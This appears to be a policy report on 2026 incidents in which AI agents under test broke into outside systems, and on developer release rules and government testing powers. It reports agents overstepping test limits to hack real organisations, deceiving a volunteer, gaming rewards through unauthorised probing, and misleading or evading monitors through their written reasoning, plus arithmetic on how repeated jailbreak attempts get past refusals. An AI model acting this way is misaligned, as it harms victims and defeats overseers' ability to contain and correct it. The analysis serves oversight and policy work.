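| AISI's, mainly Claude Mythos 5 | Solve the exercise, with no ban on involving outsiders | The model's reasoning gave a mixed picture | AISI, within about three days |

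The "four months" is an upper limit, because Anthropic says only that the earliest of its first three incidents dates from April. The delays are still much longer than the attacks, as Anthropic's runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours. A tester who reviews transcripts afterwards can inform the victims and correct the fault, but cannot prevent the break-in.

Developers could not count on victims to notice the intrusions. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement, so a developer that reports no incidents may not have searched.

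### A failure of containment or of conduct?

On one reading, the testers failed to contain their agents. Anthropic's four incidents support this most clearly, since closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic first reacted to AISI's incident in a similar way, calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. A tester who accepts this reading would cut off outside networks by default, check every possible connection before a run, state which systems are in scope, confirm the task is solvable, and stop the run automatically if an agent strays.

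The other reading is that the models behaved badly and the open connection only gave them the opportunity. AISI's case is the best evidence for this. The agents had internet access by design, but nobody had told them to deceive a volunteer programmer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Results for other developers' models were similar but less prominent.

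On this reading, developers should change how they train models. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of computer systems increased during one of the training runs behind its research model, because the model sometimes earned rewards that way. Developers can remove such rewards. They can also set impossible tasks and reward the model for giving up. Anthropic had early versions of such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the final version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Its staff also found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake.

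Newer models behave better in Anthropic's simulations. In one based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31% for Claude Opus 5. These rates are hard to apply to real systems because the newer models took such actions only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were simulated.

A simple calculation shows how the two remedies combine. If testers carry out N runs, the chance that an agent has a path to outside systems is q, and the chance that an agent with such a path breaks in is r, then

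expected break-ins = N × q × r

If q and r are both 1%, testers should expect ten break-ins in 100,000 runs. Containment reduces q, and better training reduces r. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severe actions at a rate about 2.5 times lower than Mythos 5 did. Disconnecting a test network that someone had left open by mistake should cut q by far more than that, so containment is the more urgent remedy for tests. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, though it also treated the models' conduct as a cause.

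But containment can fail against a capable agent. In OpenAI's test, the agents themselves raised q by finding a path out, then shared what they had found with hundreds of others. Outside tests, many agents also need the internet for their work. An agent researching medicine spending must visit public websites, and its operator must rely partly on its judgement about which files it may open.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the monitor that is supposed to catch its bad conduct. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

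## How do developers decide whether to release such a model?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely followed their own rules in deciding how to release GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in the company's safety framework. Anthropic moved more slowly with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April and gave first to defenders.

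### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold needs a definition of the dangerous ability, evidence on whether a model has it, someone to judge that evidence, and a consequence if the threshold is met. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all four. It deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

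OpenAI's staff start with automated tests. For each test, they set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the capability level being tested for. They can add slower assessments, such as those by experts or outside testers. They treat the results as a lower limit on what a model can do, because attackers may later find better ways to use it.

At OpenAI, a panel of the company's own leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including a separate report on the planned safeguards, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision; no score triggers it automatically. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members and can act without them, but the board can reverse the decision.

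The framework has two levels for cybersecurity:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
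| What OpenAI must do | Have safeguards in place before release and before large-scale internal use | Have safeguards in place during development, and halt development until it has specified what a Critical standard requires |

The line between High and Critical is blurry. In a separate explanation of "High", OpenAI included models that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, so that ability alone does not make a model Critical. The difference depends on phrases such as "many" and "without human intervention", which the framework does not quantify.

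Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets no equivalent level of cyber ability at which Anthropic must strengthen its protections or hold a model back. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic explains that the policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that the company covers some legal requirements, such as California's, in separate documents.

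Anthropic instead publishes a general report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve.

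Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has capability levels for cyberattacks, which it treats as a form of misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its strictest rules for "Critical Capability Levels" and says it applies some protections before a model reaches them. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

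### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI's decision on Astra overlapped with its response to the Hugging Face attack, although Astra took no part in that attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical", and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
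| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical" and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |

The first public warning came the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

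OpenAI based the "Critical" rating partly on benchmarks and partly on long tests against real software. In the long tests, experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, but no suggestions about where to look. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser that, as the experts later realised, lacked some of the usual protections. It then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. This second result is more persuasive because the missing protections can't explain it. In a test on an operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's permissions into full control within 12 hours.

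The safeguards had to deal with people misusing Astra and with Astra overreaching by itself. To prevent misuse, OpenAI combined refusal training with filters that examine the model's internal activity as it writes, a second model that checks suspicious answers, and restrictions on risky accounts. To prevent overreach, it trained Astra to respect limits and extended a version of its internal monitoring to customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used for internal monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored.

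In one test, OpenAI recreated part of the Hugging Face situation by giving models very hard or impossible tasks from ExploitGym and planting a tempting alternative target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the alternative target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that the test covered only two planted services, so Astra could still overstep elsewhere. In simulated office work, for example, Astra tried to get around a barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

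Monitoring has gaps too. The monitoring system for customers runs alongside the agent, so an agent may do harm before it is stopped, and some requests sent by other companies' software lack the information needed to pause a whole conversation. Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted target, a monitor with access to everything caught every successful attack, but one with access only to the written reasoning caught far fewer once Astra knew about the monitor. AISI examined Astra's ability to evade monitoring before the release, but it did not have time to complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, which are the most relevant to intrusions.

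OpenAI also limited what most customers can do. In its tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a working demonstration of a software flaw, while Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. These gaps show that the limits work on ordinary requests and that OpenAI depends heavily on vetting people well. Anyone who took over a Daybreak Blue account would get far more help with an attack, which may be why OpenAI requires extra login security for individual members.

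Whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development is debatable. It paused much of the work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training. OpenAI could argue that it had specified a Critical standard by announcing stricter controls, so the rule no longer required a halt. But the framework gives example safeguards and security practices only for "High". In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", but the revision was still under way when Astra did, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

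OpenAI therefore judged Astra by the general test of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected to this phrase because it could apply to any dangerous ability at any level. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI wrote a safeguards report, but they have no agreed measure of whether the safeguards are good enough.

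### What a refusal rate is worth

OpenAI measured refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra (95% confidence interval: 88.4% to 94.4%) and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used prompts written by other AI models, which it had instructed to get past the refusals of its earlier models. These prompts suited the earlier models' weaknesses, so the comparison somewhat favors Astra. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

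The remaining 8.5% matters a great deal because an attacker can try again. If a model refuses each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

P = 1 − rⁿ

| Attempts | Chance that one gets through, GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance that one gets through, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99% | 59% |
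| 20 | over 99.9% | 83% |

On average, an attacker would need about 12 attempts with Astra and between two and three with Sol. The improvement makes the attacker's work take about five times longer, which is useful but would not stop a determined attacker.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose instead that 8.5% of prompts always work and the rest never do. Repeating a failed prompt would not help, but an attacker who found a working prompt could reuse and share it. OpenAI therefore looks especially for "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that get past a model's refusals for many different requests. In its own searches, OpenAI found new ways to get help with building attacks, and it added protections against them. Four outside companies that tested Astra with its safeguards on found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

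The 91.5% also describes the model alone, without filters or account controls. These could change the result a lot, because each refused attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. If a prompt gets through with probability a, and the developer closes the account after a refused attempt with probability b, then the chance of getting a prompt through before losing the account is

P = a / (a + (1 − a) × b)

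If Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of an attacker's requests, the attacker has about a 48% chance of success before losing the account if OpenAI closes it after one refusal in ten, and about a 16% chance if it does so after one in two. At 48% per account, an attacker with three accounts has about an 86% chance. Keeping banned users from coming back may therefore matter as much as raising the refusal rate by a few percentage points.

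An intrusion may also need the model's cooperation over hundreds of actions, so getting one answer is far from completing it. Attackers can make that cooperation easier to get by splitting the work into requests that look innocent, as the Chinese state-sponsored group did in 2025. Testing whether a model refuses openly disallowed requests provides little evidence of how well it resists that tactic. Partly for this reason, OpenAI now looks at a longer span of activity when it monitors high-risk users.

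OpenAI also runs a test that is closer to an attacker's situation. Automated attackers talk to the model over several turns and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. A regulator or customer would learn more from such a result than from a single refusal rate, provided the developer also reported the number of attempts.

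### Claude Mythos Preview and staged access

Anthropic relied more on limiting who could use the model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme, but not to the public. It later widened access, and in June it released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. A US directive also restricted who could use Anthropic's models.

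Staged access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. How long this head start lasts depends on how soon rival developers release comparable models. By May, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had matched the first tested version of Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, but remained far behind it on the browser flaws in ExploitBench. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably delayed attackers' access to an unusual ability to exploit browser flaws, but did much less to delay their access to an agent that could work through a weakly defended network.

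OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards when it released Astra. It made the model available to paying customers within days and used refusals, filters and monitoring to block dangerous uses. A small programme is easier to supervise, and its members are less likely to be criminals. But it leaves out most of the organisations that need protection, including small firms and charities, which benefit only when a member fixes software that they use. OpenAI's approach gives many more defenders some help with checking and repairing code, but it also gives many more attackers a chance to look for a way past the safeguards.

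In September, Anthropic found that none of the cyberattacks it knew of had used its Mythos or Fable models. This is some evidence in favor of caution about access, though careful attackers may have avoided the most closely watched models.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research into more capable AI. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold requiring these steps, but over the year the company held back its models at least as firmly as the developer with two such thresholds.

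### The developer as rule-maker, tester and judge

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest because the company that profits from a release also writes the rule, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model passes. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026 without extra protections that the company's own framework required.

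The disagreement was about whether those protections, which guard against a model's own misconduct, apply only to models that can work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI defended itself by saying the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin's reading fits the text better, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk from a "High" cyber model but not in the requirement itself, which covers any large-scale internal use of such a model. Whichever reading is correct, OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, as the Midas Project argued.

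Developers can also change their own release rules. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026 and had published four further versions of the policy by 8 July. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it makes promises about future models less reliable.

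Anthropic replies that a pause by one company may not make the world safer, because less careful developers who continued would set the pace, and those who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, adds that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but a weaker one for having no cyber threshold at all, because Anthropic could publish a threshold that required only stronger safeguards or an explanation.

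OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and weaker safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions guard against a race to the bottom, but a rival's careless release can still lead OpenAI to lower its own standard.

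There is also evidence that the frameworks constrain developers to some extent. OpenAI gave its own model, Astra, the most serious rating available, which brought delays, extra costs and public attention. It could have kept Astra at "High" by interpreting "hardened" more strictly, and Irregular's finding that Astra beat no fully hardened target would have partly supported that choice. AISI's later results are consistent with the rating OpenAI chose.

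The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is much harder to check. OpenAI published a summary of its internal safeguards report and sensibly left out details that could help attackers. As a result, either outsiders must trust the people who made the decision, or someone independent must read the full report. Anthropic's policy requires this kind of outside review when a model can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public report leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Extreme cyber abilities alone would not trigger the requirement.

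### Harm that a release decision cannot prevent

Developers use their models internally before they release them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release decision would have kept that model out of the attack. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on large-scale internal use of "High" models, but OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

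OpenAI has since moved some of the checks earlier. It let staff use Astra widely as a coding agent only after the model had passed a set of alignment tests and completed an initial period of restricted use. Anthropic's rule for internal models is looser. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of misconduct or runaway research than earlier models did, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, though its staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

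Access controls also fail when the wrong person holds a valid account. The French-speaking activist described earlier ran a month-long campaign using other people's API keys, and a criminal can likewise buy access from someone who has passed the identity checks. Accounts with fewer restrictions are more valuable to thieves. Refusals and filters still apply, but the developer may misjudge how far to trust the user.

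Open-weight models are the most serious limit on staged access, because once developers have published a model's parameters, they cannot widen access gradually while watching for misuse. The decision to publish therefore has to rest on what the model can do after users have removed its refusals. OpenAI's framework treats publishing a model's parameters as a change that can require a new assessment, and suggests that testers retrain the model to see what an attacker could get from it. The framework applies only to OpenAI, however, and most of the models the FBI found in attackers' copies of Artex came from Chinese developers. Any head start from withholding a closed model lasts only until someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability.

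## Which governments can test these models, and on what authority?

The British and US governments test closed frontier models only when the developers agree. The EU can legally require access through its AI Office, but it has had that power only since 2 August 2026 and has few people to use it. The table compares AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI Office and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency that gained a role in June.

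| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | NSA (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can demand | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, access to the model, changes |
| What it gets by agreement | Models, often with safeguards off | Models, often with safeguards off | Up to 30 days' early access for the government | Commitments under a Code of Practice |
| When it tests | Before and after release | Before and after release | Before release | When documents are not enough, or after an expert warning |
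| What it publishes | Detailed results | Reportedly no capability reports since June 2026 | Nothing, as its tests are classified | No duty to publish its evaluations |
| What it can stop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Availability of a model in the EU |

### AISI: access by agreement

AISI is part of a government department and is not a regulator. It tests a closed model when the developer agrees, so the developer has a say in how early testing starts. For example, AISI did not have time to finish some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra before release.

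Within these limits, AISI has had good access. It has tested models with their safeguards off, both before and after release.

AISI also publishes enough for outsiders to judge its results, including the number of runs, the token budget and mistakes in its own set-up. It reports on cyber ranges and on shorter tests such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player exploits a weakness to find hidden data. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises.

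Developers have good reasons to cooperate, since they get specialist testing and an outside opinion they can cite. The arrangement is weakest when a developer expects a bad result, because the developer can decline the test or send the model too late for the result to affect the release.

Governments need no agreement to test open-weight models. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the company billed as the largest open-weight model, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Any government with enough computers can run such a model and remove its refusals. But testers get no head start, because attackers can download the model on the same day.

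### CAISI and the classified tests

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). On paper, CAISI's access resembles AISI's. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed the agreements, some on unreleased models, ExecutiveGov (2026) reports.

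The public has learned much less from CAISI. In June, the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking why.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute now also serves as its acting director. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By then, its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in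 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI.

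An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gave the central role in cyber testing to the NSA. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process, which works in four steps:

1. National security officials build classified tests of cyber ability.
2. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. These become "covered frontier models".
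3. A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences.

A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials who must be consulted in the process.

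Thirty days is long enough to run a demanding test that already exists. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours, so 12 consecutive runs would take about 21 days, and testers can run several at once. But thirty days is far too short to build a new range. Zero Energy took five months to build, so the government has to prepare tests before it sees the models.

Developers are free to refuse to take part. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance, although some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, still calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

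The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for these tests of models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages of records through a request and a lawsuit, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation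 framework has been partly revealed*).

There is a sensible case for some secrecy, because published test questions could end up in a model's training data and detailed results could help attackers. But these risks do not explain why the government should withhold the general rules, such as how a firm becomes a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors, because they do not depend on AI developers for money. Involving them would take extra time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, but they could check the tests themselves in advance.

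A review before release also misses what developers do with models internally. Forlini reports that the US government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The attack on Hugging Face began two days later. Most of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, which such a review would not have covered.

### The AI Office's legal powers

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the large-scale risks they find, protect the models from attackers, and report serious incidents. These risks include cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act therefore covers both an agent directed by a criminal and one that exceeds its limits on its own.

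The developer tests the model first, and the AI Office checks whether the testing was good enough. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply. Signatories agree, with some exceptions, to let qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models, and to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta had not signed by May, when *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described it as the most prominent developer outside the Code. Companies that refuse to sign are still subject to the Act. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and send other developers more requests for information.

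Christoph describes three powers, which the Office can use in order of severity:

- **Documents.** The Office can demand technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance.
- **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must provide access, which can include source code.
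- **Changes.** The Office can require the developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. Refusing to provide information or access can itself lead to a fine.

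The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and would turn to these formal powers if the dialogues failed, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If a developer promises during a formal dialogue to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. This could be faster than a dispute over a fine, provided the promise is specific enough to check.

Developers do not need the Office's approval before they release a model. They have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply, but this matters little for cyber agents, since every model known to have completed one of AISI's ranges dates from 2026. Models used only inside a company may be a more important gap. The duties apply to models on the EU market, so it is uncertain how far the Office could examine an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

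The unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, The Next Web reports. It covers four broad risks (biological attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation), so an equal split would put nine people on each. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the number in that unit.

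The Office can hire outside evaluators, but few people are qualified to test frontier models. Even with a legal right to access a model, the Office needs a cyber range to test it on and people to read long records of what the agent did.

Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission has promised a plan for structured access. The Office can now demand access, and how quickly it gets the next such model will be a good test of whether its new powers work.

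The Commission's enforcement of another EU law gives some reason for both hope and caution. It gained comparable powers over large online platforms in 2023 and within months opened proceedings against X, then against several other companies. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still changed companies' behaviour, but notes that the team responsible had more staff and years of experience from competition law.

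### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers protection against unintended access to computer systems, the problem behind the summer's incidents (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

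The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding, although its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The original text set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as "nonbinding". By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will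 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

None of these commitments gives the government a right to test a model. Unlike AISI's tests, an audit could still check whether a company's staff respond to alerts and whether its sandboxes have open connections. A good audit might have found both weaknesses at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the auditor could examine internal tests as well as released products. The company also hires the auditor, so the public has little reason to trust a favourable report unless it can see what the auditor examined.

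### The export-control directive

The US government has shown that it can cut off access to a model without a licensing law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order ruling out mandatory licences, Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

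The Commerce Department issued the directive under its export-control powers, which let the government restrict sensitive technology on national security grounds. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

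Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with safeguards and gave selected users Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cyber work such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

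The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

Csernatoni and Pawlak's 6 July paper described the directive as still in force. The models were available again by 4 August, and Forlini reports that the government had first worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security. AISI was already running Mythos 5 in late July, so at least some foreign testers had access by then.

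The episode shows that a government with a suitable law can stop access quickly, but export controls are poorly matched to the danger. They depend on who the user is, and an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. As Anthropic described it, the ban also had no exception for foreign safety testers, so it could have prevented AISI from checking the weakness that worried the US government.

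Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but argued for a process set out in law that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government might reply that publishing a method of bypassing safeguards would help attackers. It could address both concerns by sharing the evidence in confidence with the developer and a security-cleared reviewer, and publishing its reasons in general terms.

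The directive may also have put more pressure on developers to take part in voluntary testing. A developer that has seen the government cut off a rival's best models has a strong reason to cooperate before its own release, even though the June order does not require it to.

### Which approach has told the public more?

Voluntary access has so far produced far more public knowledge of cyber capability than the AI Office's powers have, nearly all of it from AISI's published results. The AI Office had held those powers for only four months by early December, so the gap partly reflects AISI's head start.

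AISI and CAISI both test unreleased models by agreement, so access alone does not explain AISI's record. AISI also has about eight times CAISI's budget and has continued to publish. A government that wants the public to understand these risks therefore has to protect its testers' freedom to publish as well as their access to models.

The AI Office can compel a developer to give it information, but it has no general duty to publish what it learns. The law also did not ensure that officials heard promptly about the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

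The strongest argument for legal power is that developers can stop cooperating. If a leading developer stopped sending models to AISI, the public could lose its best independent evidence about that company's agents, and AISI could do little to stop this. The AI Office could still demand access, but it would need staff and cyber ranges to use it. The EU, Britain and the United States belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for testing advanced AI, which could help the Office build on AISI's work.

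## When must an intrusion by an AI agent be reported?

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California required developers to report certain AI incidents, but its officials said this one fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a reportable incident into laws that take effect in 2027. The EU uses a different definition, and commentators disagree about whether it covered the attack. Most of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 therefore comes from voluntary disclosures, victims, journalists and outside researchers.

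### The parts of a reporting duty

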